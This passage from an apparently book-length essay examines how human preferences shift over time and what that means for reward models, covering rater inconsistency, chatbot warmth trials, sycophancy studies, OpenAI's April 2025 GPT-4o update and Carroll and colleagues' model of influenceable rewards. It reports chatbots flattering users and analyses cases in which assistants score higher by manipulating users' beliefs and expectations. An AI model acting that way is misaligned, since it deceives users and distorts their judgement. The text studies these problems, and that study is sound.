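For the least stable group, the models' prediction errors also tended to grow with the number of answers since training. This trend was significant for models trained on three of the first four sessions and fell just short of significance for the other. Constant noise would make a model equally bad at predicting next week's answers and next month's, so growing error suggests that something changed. But people might only have become more tired or bored.

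Each repeated scenario appeared twice in a session, which helps distinguish changed minds from noise. Suppose a woman contradicts herself 20% of the time within a session. If her first and last sessions also disagree 20% of the time, noise is enough to explain the disagreement. If they disagree 50% of the time while she still contradicts herself only 20% of the time within each session, her judgement has probably changed. Response stability combines both kinds of disagreement in one number.

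### Do raters of chatbot answers change their minds too?

People's ratings of ordinary chatbot answers are at least as unstable as their judgements about hypothetical transplants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had first called it slightly better.

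If a rater gives her usual answer 80% of the time, two of her answers will match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The chatbot result is therefore about what we would expect from the least stable kidney scenarios, though ten people are too few for a precise comparison.

Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow the term **non-attitude** from survey research for an answer that someone gives only because a question requires one. In PRISM, a public collection of chatbot ratings, they found one person who scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as non-attitudes. They classified cases partly by judging whether the content gave people anything to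 have a preference about. Scale recalibration could also explain some of the differences, because people gave scores rather than comparisons.

Inconsistency in ratings doesn't always average out. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But these raters may also have been more lenient, in which case removing them also removes a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

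Other studies examined the effects of long labelling jobs on annotators. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, fell from 92 to 60 on a 100-point scale over successive batches of text. Annotators confused all the labels with one another more often, and they gave the same label in longer runs, a sign of "autopilot". This looks like fatigue or haste rather than a change of mind, because a new view of what counts as negative should mainly affect borderline cases.

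Annotators can also get better with practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues had 25 people identify persuasion techniques in invented dialogues. Each labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again. On average they kept 65% of their original labels for each technique. They often replaced a vague label with a more specific one, and the experts among them agreed slightly more with one another the second time, which suggests learning.

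Language models given 30 of the later examples scored 0.536 on a measure of overlap with the annotators' other labels, compared with 0.521 for the earlier examples. The higher score is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the same annotators produced the test labels after a session that clarified the instructions. The later examples may have matched those labels better because they shared the same conventions, even if those conventions were no more accurate.

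### From 80% to 20%

Suppose a rater compares patients A and B 50 times in her early sessions and chooses A 40 times, then compares them 50 times in her late sessions and chooses A only 10 times. A reward model fitted to the early answers puts A about 1.4 points ahead, since $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$, and one fitted to the late answers puts A about 1.4 points behind. A model fitted to all 100 answers gives A and B the same score, as with the annotator in the earlier example who switched from blunt answers to warm ones.

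Luck can't plausibly explain a swing from 40 to 10, but it could easily explain a similar swing with fewer answers. If a rater is indifferent and answers five times in each period, she has about a 7% chance of going from at least four choices of A to at most one, or the reverse. Among 400 such raters, about 28 would seem to have changed their minds.

What the reward model *should* learn depends on the cause:

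| What happened | Right target |
|---|---|
| She was always indifferent, and a short run of answers happened to swing | Indifference, as in the pooled data |
| By the late sessions she was tired and looked only at the number of children | Her early 80% |
| She learned what a failed transplant does to patients, and now cares more about the risk of rejection | Her late 20%, if what she learned is true |
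| She came to believe that parents should have priority | Disputed; her late 20% if she endorses the change and the system is meant to represent her current view |

The pooled score is right only in the first row. In the last row, a system that advises her personally has good reason to follow her new view. A hospital deciding whom to treat has less reason to, because the patients have a stake in the rule and her change of mind doesn't show that the old rule was unfair.

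The second and fourth rows could produce identical answers, since in both she ends up choosing whoever has more children. Keswani and colleagues face the same ambiguity with the participants who came to use fewer features. Those people might have been saving effort, which would make their early answers a better guide, or working out what mattered to them, in which case developers should use the later ones. Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if it comes from something like reflection or experience, and arbitrary if it comes from something like fatigue. They conclude that choices alone can't show which kind of change has happened.

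Collecting more answers helps with only some kinds of noise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that temporary moods tend to cancel out over many ratings if they are independent and centred on a stable preference. But if stressful work pushes many raters in the same direction for months, the reward model will learn the effects of the stress. They present this as a hypothesis to test and have no new data on whether it happens.

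### Reweighting, noise correction and asking why

Keswani and colleagues discuss several remedies, including giving recent answers more weight. If each late answer counts three times as much as an early one, the rater's support for A falls from 50% to 35%. This is an improvement if she has learned something, but if she was tired, it gives her worst answers more influence.

Newer methods for forgetting old preferences make the same assumption. *PEARL* (2026) mainly tests its method on simulated users whose preferences suddenly reverse. In another test, 75% of users change quickly and then settle, and the method ends 3.6 points ahead of a simpler one in average reward. But the simulation defines the new preference as the correct one, so these tests don't show what the method would do with a tired rater.

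A second remedy is to train the reward model to allow for mistakes. Suppose a rater records the opposite of what she means with probability $\varepsilon$. If she chooses A with observed frequency $p$, the corrected frequency is

$$q = \frac{p - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives $q = 0.875$, so her preference for A is stronger than it looks. But if $p$ is 0.5, as in the pooled data, $q$ is 0.5 for any error rate below one half. The correction assumes that she has a constant preference and sometimes makes mistakes, so it can't recover two opposite preferences from their average.

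Mistakes also do more damage on close calls, where raters are least stable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models after deliberately reversing 30% of the labels. For the smaller of two models, reversing labels on the closest comparisons changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for reversals on the clearest comparisons. But developers can't simply drop the close calls, because, as Boerstler and colleagues note, these comparisons reveal the most about where a person draws the line between two considerations.

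The third remedy is to ask people for their reasons. This could separate the tired rater from the one who now favours parents, but people's explanations aren't always reliable. In another experiment, Wu had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the answer they had *rejected* as their choice. They failed to point out the swap 91% of the time, and many defended the answer they had rejected. Some had probably noticed and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Still, a reason given afterwards may have nothing to do with the original choice.

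Specific questions may work better than general ones. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what PRISM participants said they cared about with how they rated answers. The participants' general priorities revealed little about which concrete features they rewarded, but their written comments revealed more. For example, people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. In the kidney study, too, the participants with the most stable answers named more features as important than their choices seemed to depend on.

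So it may be more useful to show the rater her early and late answers to the same scenario and ask why they differ. If she says she learned about rejection, a researcher can check what she read and whether she now gives rejection more weight in her other choices. Her explanation deserves more trust if it fits those choices as well as the reversal.

### Answers that never change

All these methods start from a change in someone's answers, so they can't detect an adaptive preference that formed before the first session. Suppose an obese woman has kidney disease, and her local hospital has never offered transplants to obese patients. She used to want a transplant, but after years of dialysis she has come to think that kidneys should go to other people. She chooses the patient of normal weight every time in all five sessions. Her response stability is 1, and her session models agree as closely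 as 60 answers allow.

The participants' options also stayed the same throughout the study. The average time from the first session to the fifth was just over eight days, and every question offered one kidney and two patients. Someone who would rather hold a lottery, or change the law to increase donation, couldn't choose either and might never have thought of them. The clerk from the earlier example would likewise have ranked office work above nursing in every session, because asking her again doesn't offer her a college place.

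A developer who trusted only consistent raters would keep all of the dialysis patient's answers, but might discard those of another obese patient who had recently heard of a hospital that would operate on her and begun to waver.

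## Chatbot users: when ratings, enjoyment and wanting diverge

Participants in the kidney study judged invented patients for about eight days, whereas a chatbot user may talk to the chatbot every evening for months. By the time she rates it, those conversations may have changed how much she enjoys it and how much she would mind losing it. Her thumbs-up shows that she approved of an answer at the time, but not whether the answer helped her or what she would give up to keep the chatbot.

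A falling score is just as hard to interpret. Suppose she rates the chatbot 9 out of 10 in January and 6 in June. She may have got used to its jokes (hedonic adaptation), found out that its advice is poor (learning), or come to expect more of chatbots in general (possibly scale recalibration). Only the second explanation gives the developer a clear reason to change the advice.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cool chatbot

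The best evidence on long-term use comes from a randomized trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the same language model. The warmest joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coolest was formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version and a topic, either their personal life or British policy.

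The researchers made the versions with a **steering vector**, a fixed set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding more of the vector made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model cooler. Users find this steering harder to override than a written instruction to be friendly.

After every conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cool ones on engagement in the first conversation, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth.

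So enjoyment of the warm versions did fade slightly. Their engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the cool versions rose by 0.19 points per conversation, which accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap. If both trends continued linearly, the cool versions would catch up after about eleven more conversations. But adaptation often slows down, so they might never catch up.

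Hedonic adaptation fits the decline well. Scale recalibration is less likely, because people who had simply become stricter should also have rated helpfulness and the cool versions lower. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between warm and cool versions and didn't change significantly over the month. Learning is harder to exclude, because after ten conversations a user may notice that the jokes repeat or that she gets the same sympathy whatever she says. People's sense that the chatbot understood them also declined, by 1.7 points a week on average and faster with the warmer versions, as we'd expect if they were discovering its limits.

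Developers usually collect comparisons after a single exchange, when warmth appeals most. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such comparisons overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. They also found that moderate warmth was more popular than either extreme. The median model released in 2025 was slightly cooler than the most popular version in the trial.

### Did people want it more?

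Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking something, which means getting pleasure from it, and wanting it, which means being driven to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a strong urge to play a game he no longer enjoys.

Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. This sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cool ones. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones.

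However, most of the rise came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, people faced a weekend without the chatbot, but on the fourth they faced the end of the study and of their daily access. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a bigger loss rather than a stronger attachment. Sadness also doesn't show how someone ranks the chatbot against other ways of spending an evening.

What people said about their plans on the last day is better evidence of a changed preference. Those who had used a warm version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future than those who had used a cool one, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation each, and its warmth made no significant difference to their plans a month later. This suggests that repeated use matters, although the researchers didn't assign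 people to the two studies at random.

Participants could also stay on, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot before the researchers shut it down, and 44% did. This is weak evidence that warmth creates attachment, because the warm and cool groups didn't differ significantly overall in how many stayed, and some people may have stayed just to be polite.

The chatbot users' pleasure faded while their wish to continue remained or grew, much as the colostomy patients' distress faded while their wish for normal function remained.

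Because users were randomly assigned to a version, we can be fairly confident that warmth caused the difference in their plans. It is less clear what kind of change this was. The users may have formed a habit or an attachment, which would be a change of taste. They may also have learned something, because two-thirds had not used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year and may have discovered that they liked it.

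The other results give limited support to the learning explanation, that people had learned a warm chatbot was good for them. People didn't find the warm versions more helpful. They felt slightly better after talking to them, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the warm versions had no measurable benefit over the cool ones for emotional or social health, based on questionnaires about anxiety, loneliness and well-being. But someone can value company for reasons that such questionnaires don't cover.

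Adaptive preference in Elster's sense has the least support, because the trial gave people a new option and didn't close an old one. The change might still count as adaptive in von Weizsäcker's broader sense. A lonely man who has given up on making friends might settle for a chatbot, but the trial wasn't designed to detect that. People also became sadder when access was about to end, whereas the fox in Elster's example decided that he didn't want the grapes. They might have wanted the chatbot less a month later, and a follow-up after access ended could show whether they did.

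It would also help to know what people would give up. In a preliminary study, Kirk and colleagues asked 297 people how much they would pay for a month's access, up to £30. Asking this at the start and end of the four weeks would measure decision utility better than asking about future plans.

### How common was the mismatch?

Kirk and colleagues also estimated each person's trends in liking and wanting. They measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting by the weekly question about sadness.

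| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The study describes the 23% of users who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. A warm version of the chatbot increased the odds of this pattern by 28% compared with a cool one, or about one extra case for every 23 people. Personal conversations with a warm version produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with policy debates with a cool version.

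The 23% of people whose liking fell while their wanting rose is less alarming than it sounds. Liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%, so we would expect about 28% to show both if the two trends were unrelated. The observed share is lower, which means that liking and wanting moved together more often than they would by chance. The effect of warmth is better evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can make liking and wanting diverge.

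Not all studies find a mismatch. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more among active users than in the comparison group, and satisfaction rose by 11 points more. Those users might have been learning what the system was good for or forming a taste for it, but we can't tell which from their satisfaction.

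### Flattery and the unwritten apology

Warm chatbots are often **sycophantic**: they flatter users or agree with them too readily. When Kirk and colleagues varied the warmth of their model over a wider range, its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at the coolest setting to 89% at the warmest. A user may rate such a chatbot highly because she enjoys being told she is right.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared ratings with effects on judgement in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly gave each person either a chatbot that endorsed the user's actions or one that disapproved of them. Afterwards, people answered questions on seven-point scales:

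- Users of the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right".
- They were about half a point less willing to apologize or do something else to repair the relationship.
- They rated the quality of the answers about half a point higher. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. The effects on participants' judgement were larger. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who saw a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who saw a flattering one.

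Some of the 800 people with real conflicts were presumably in the right, but random assignment should have given both groups about the same mix of good and bad behaviour. The difference in how they judged themselves therefore came from the chatbot. Because no group got a neutral reply, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

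One conversation leaves no time for hedonic adaptation, and nobody had lost an option. The change looks most like learning from a bad source, where the user treats the chatbot's approval as evidence that she behaved well. People often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and flattery had a stronger effect on those who saw their adviser as more objective. The data can't rule out a change in values, such as some people coming to care less about making peace.

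A researcher could test this by telling users afterwards that the chatbot would have approved of whatever they had done. If they had acquired a false belief about their own conduct, the disclosure should make them more willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked equally well whether people thought the reply came from a human or an AI, but people can know that a reply came from an AI without knowing that its approval was automatic.

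Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report five studies with a total of 3,075 participants, including one that followed a representative American sample for three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-life interactions with people.

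This second finding could reflect an aspiration treadmill, in which the chatbot raised people's standard for a good listener. People might also have learned that their friends listened less well than they had thought, or their friendships might have worsened. When people could choose between styles of chatbot, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, rather than because they thought its advice was better. A developer who recorded only the choice could easily mistake it for a judgement about the advice.

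### A thumbs-up before the message is sent

Experiments like these can't show how often such problems arise in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used AI models to classify the conversations, which protected users' privacy. They were looking for conversations that might lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really her own, or to actions that didn't fit her values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300.

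To study ratings, they used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were below average when there were signs that users had already made judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their values. Some users, for instance, had sent an ex-partner a message drafted by Claude and then written that "it wasn't me".

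The study didn't follow users over time, so it can't show that they were pleased at first and sorry later. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and the researchers could detect regret only if it appeared in that same conversation. Users who feel regret a week later may never come back to say so. The researchers also identified many of these cases because the user expressed regret, so low ratings are to be expected. The sample is unrepresentative too, since Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad.

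When someone does regret a message, she has often learned something since sending it, such as how the other person took it. Her regret doesn't always mean the message was a mistake, because a sensible message can get a cruel reply. "It wasn't me" suggests a different complaint, that she would have put things in her own way if she had thought about it. The study can't measure how common each kind of regret is, and it gives no direct evidence of hedonic adaptation or adaptive preference.

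False beliefs are a harder problem, because users who seemed to have adopted them, and in some cases acted on them, still gave above-average ratings. If a chatbot has convinced a man that his colleagues are spying on him, he may be even more grateful when the developer asks for another rating a month later. Later ratings are better evidence than early ones only if the user has had a chance to discover what went wrong.

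Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favoured the risky conversations that users seemed to like. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to pick the best answers. The share of disempowering answers changed little. So the reward model hadn't simply copied the preferences behind the thumbs-ups, but it didn't correct for them either.

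### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already had trouble with thumbs-up data. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

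OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Training combined several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and popular with users. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can be enough to reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a man asks whether to send his sister an angry message. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and an agreeable one 5, while the signal from user ratings gives them 5 and 9. If user ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the totals are

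$$\text{frank} = 8(1-w) + 5w, \qquad \text{agreeable} = 5(1-w) + 9w.$$

With $w = 0.2$, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. With $w = 0.5$, the agreeable one wins by 7 to 6.5. The two answers tie at $w = 3/7$, or about 0.43. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not disclosed the real weights.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

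None of the four changes is needed to explain the episode. Users may have liked agreeable answers all along, and the update gave that preference more influence over training. They may also have grown tired of the praise or learned to distrust it, but OpenAI's accounts contain no ratings over time that could show this.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It also decided to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings were good. Three months later, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI announced that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

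According to the same announcement, OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them. In the trial of warm and cool chatbots, however, warmth increased people's wish for AI companionship without making the chatbot more helpful, so people may come back for something other than usefulness. Training a chatbot on return visits could also reward it for making people miss it.

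Asking users about their long-term goals may help as much as asking them later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for waiting, because immediate feedback gives too much weight to surface qualities such as fluency, and people can judge an answer better once they have acted on it and learned something. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), researchers showed people pairs of answers, one from an ordinary model and one from a version trained to behave less like an oracle, and compared preferences for short-term and long-term goals. Their results suggest that current models suit people's immediate preferences but may not suit their longer-term ones, such as learning to reason for themselves. A person can hold both preferences at the same time, so a difference between them needn't mean that she has changed her mind.

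Newer models may be less sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, which developers have since replaced, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that sycophancy had been declining across model generations. It added that reducing sycophancy wouldn't be enough, because many users ask the chatbot to make judgements for them.

### Users who have learned what helps

These findings could lead a developer to the opposite mistake of treating every strong attachment to a chatbot as a distortion. Consider a man with a stammer who uses one to rehearse phone calls. He finds it delightful at first. After four months the novelty has gone and he rates it lower for engagement, but he would be much more upset to lose it because he now makes calls that he used to avoid. Kirk and colleagues' method would put him among the 23% with signs of dependency, because their measure of liking leaves out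 helpfulness, and people can want to keep something useful even if it doesn't engage them.

He can't be typical of the *extra* cases that the warm versions produced, because people didn't find those versions more helpful on average. But he could easily be one of the people who would have shown the pattern with any version. The largest group in the trial, 45%, came to like and want the chatbot more at the same time, as we'd expect of people who had found a good use for it.

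The rising ratings of the cool versions are another reason not to dismiss preferences that develop with use. People may have learned to value a chatbot that answered the question without small talk, or they may just have got used to its manner. If developers ignored later ratings because habit might have shaped them, they would lose the best evidence in favour of the cool versions.

Relying on advice is not a sign of distortion either. Sharma and colleagues point out that people reasonably defer to doctors, and that someone who uses satellite navigation has lost little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. They still classify it as a moderate risk when a user regularly hands over significant decisions. A tenant who has found that the chatbot's letters get her boiler repaired, when her own never did, has a reason to prefer them, even though she might look as if she had surrendered her judgement.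 Anyone could check that reason against the landlord's replies.

Chatbot use sometimes benefits and harms the same person. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a survey in which people who used chatbots more often were more attached to them, and attachment was linked both to greater well-being and to a less clear sense of self. A survey taken at a single time can't show whether attachment caused either. Even if it caused both, a user might reasonably think the greater well-being mattered more, and a thumbs-up wouldn't show whether she had noticed the effect on her sense of self.

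A developer would learn more about the man with the stammer from the number of calls he makes than from his ratings or his distress at losing the chatbot. It would also help to know whether he can now make some calls without rehearsing.

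## An assistant that can change what its user wants

In the trial of warm and cool chatbots, the chatbot's manner changed how much people wanted AI companionship. An assistant trained to satisfy its users can therefore score higher either by doing more of what they want or by making them easier to satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) described this problem mathematically, compared eight ways of deciding which of a user's preferences an assistant should serve, and found a serious flaw in each.

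### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's step-by-step choices as a **Markov decision process**. The process has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R$ that scores each step. The agent looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest expected total reward over $H$ steps.

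In that model the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a variable $\theta$ for the user's "cognitive state", which covers anything about her that affects how she evaluates the agent's actions. The result is a **Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process**, which consists of

$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle, \qquad T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

$\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the user could be in, and each state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. An action can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world, so the user may score the same action differently before and after it is taken.

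This definition doesn't specify what the agent should maximize. If one policy is best according to every reward function the user could come to have, the agent can follow it. Otherwise someone has to choose which reward functions count, a situation Carroll and colleagues call **normatively ambiguous**.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a believer. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to normal. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points for being left alone and −100 for being shown a theory. Bob the believer gives −100 for being left alone and 100 for a theory. Suppose he starts out ordinary and the system acts once a day for five days:

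| Whose scores count | Leave Bob alone | Show him theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 50 | −500 |
| Bob as he is each day | 50 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 |

In the middle row, the system loses 100 points on the first day and gains 100 on each of the next four. Over $H$ days it scores $100H - 200$ by converting Bob and $10H$ by leaving him alone, so converting him scores higher when $H$ is three or more. If only Bob's final view counts, converting him scores higher even over a single day.

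Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she hates being nudged, but once she has started exercising she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge her, yet it seems obvious that the system should respect ordinary Bob. A rule based only on the numbers can't give both answers, because it must treat the two cases alike.

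### Eight objectives

An engineer might try to avoid the choice by treating $\theta$ as one more part of the state and using a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues reply that this either leaves the question open or quietly adopts the rule in the second row of Bob's table. They set out eight possible objectives:

| Preferences that count | Bob's result | Can it reward unwanted influence? | What welcome change can it block? |
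|---|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | Left alone | Yes, as a means to the original goal | Anything the user didn't value at the start |
| Those at each moment | Converted | Yes, especially over long periods | Change that makes the user harder to please |
| Those at the end | Converted | Yes, more than any other | Change that makes the user harder to please |
| Those the user would have had at each moment without the system | Left alone | Yes, as a means to those preferences | Improvement beyond what would have happened anyway |
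| Those at each moment, but the system may not alter them | Left alone | No | All change that the system causes |
| Those at this moment, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Yes, if it pays at once | Change that takes time to pay off |
| One set that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Yes | Depends on the pick |
| All sets the user could come to have, each with a veto | Left alone | Only if every possible self accepts it | Anything that one possible self opposes |

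The first row is the most surprising, because it means a system can have a reason to change its user's preferences even if it ignores the later ones. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so a system that serves his original wish has a reason to frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two units, as he originally wanted, but he is so anxious about falling short that he scores his new situation at −5.

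A similar problem affects the fourth row. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Without the assistant he would go on longing, so an assistant that serves the preferences he would have without its influence pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted recommender system keeps serving it. Planning further ahead removes that incentive but creates others. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that tries to satisfy whatever preferences the user has at each moment. For a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions, they prove that if a changed user would yield a higher long-run average reward than an unchanged one, the system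 will change her once it plans far enough ahead. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender that chooses one video at a time is still looking further ahead if it scores each video by the predicted length of the whole session.

The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, which they call **ParetoUD**. For every reward function $\theta$ that the user could come to have, the policy $\pi$ must do at least as well as inaction:

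$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some selves without making it worse for others. This works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which is better, but both would rather have had either career than stay stuck, so the assistant may encourage either. For Bob and Diana, though, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

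Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can either allow only influence that is good from every point of view, and often end up with a system that does nothing, or decide which influence is acceptable and risk getting it wrong. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

Developers already make this choice implicitly when they pick a training method. Recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the second row of the table, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training chatbots on human comparisons is closer to the third, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. These matches are approximate, and Carroll and colleagues list several idealized assumptions behind them.

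### Where the four changes fit

The model represents changes in $\theta$ but not their causes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that $\theta$ can include moods, beliefs and temporary satisfaction as well as preferences, because methods for learning rewards from people don't separate them. They think a change of belief probably shouldn't count as a change in the reward function, but add that tracking beliefs separately would still require a rule against the assistant improving its score by deceiving the user.

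Which objective works depends on the reason for the change. Take the clerk's careers assistant again, and suppose that it starts working with her while she still hopes to become a nurse and that her answers change over the following year:

| What happens during the year | If her first preferences count | If her last preferences count |
|---|---|---|
| She gives up on nursing because no college will have her | The assistant keeps looking for a way in | Talking her out of nursing scores well |
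| Her disappointment fades, but she still wants to be a nurse | The assistant keeps looking, as it should | It should keep looking, but if her ratings stand in for her preferences, soothing her may score just as well |
| She learns what night shifts are like | It keeps suggesting nursing | It drops the subject, but a false story about night shifts would have scored as well |
| She comes to care more about her choir | It keeps suggesting nursing | It drops the subject, but steering her towards any taste that is easy to satisfy would also have scored well |

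Counting her first preferences gives a good result in the top row only because the assistant started working with her before she gave up on nursing. If she had already given up, the assistant would treat clerking as her goal from the first day. It would have no reason to tell her if a college opened a course for people without certificates. The rule that protects ordinary Bob from manipulation would therefore preserve her adaptive preference.

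Counting the preferences she would have had without the assistant is no better here. Without help she would have given up by the summer, so under this rule the assistant should stop helping from then on. ParetoUD has a different problem, because one of the people she could become is a contented clerk who doesn't want to hear about colleges, and that self can veto the help.

Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples shows how a system can gain by lowering a user's expectations. Both versions of the user prefer to be left alone, but the influenced version gives higher scores to everything. The clerk, for example, might at first give 5 points to an ordinary week and 0 to a week in which the assistant tells her to expect less from life. Once her standards have dropped, she gives 25 to an ordinary week and 20 to a discouraging one. Over five weeks, an assistant that never discourages her earns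 25 points. If each week counts at the score she gives it at the time, the assistant does best by discouraging her for four weeks and then stopping, which earns $0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85$.

If only her final standards count, the best plan is to leave her alone for four weeks and discourage her in the last week, just before she gives her verdict. The total is $4 \times 25 + 20 = 120$. In both cases the assistant does something she opposes both before and after the change.

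She might really feel better, as in hedonic adaptation, or she might have recalibrated her scale, and the totals are the same either way. Comparisons would help, because she prefers an ordinary week to a discouraging one by 5 points whichever standards she uses. They wouldn't help with Bob, whose ranking reverses.

### Training on simulated users

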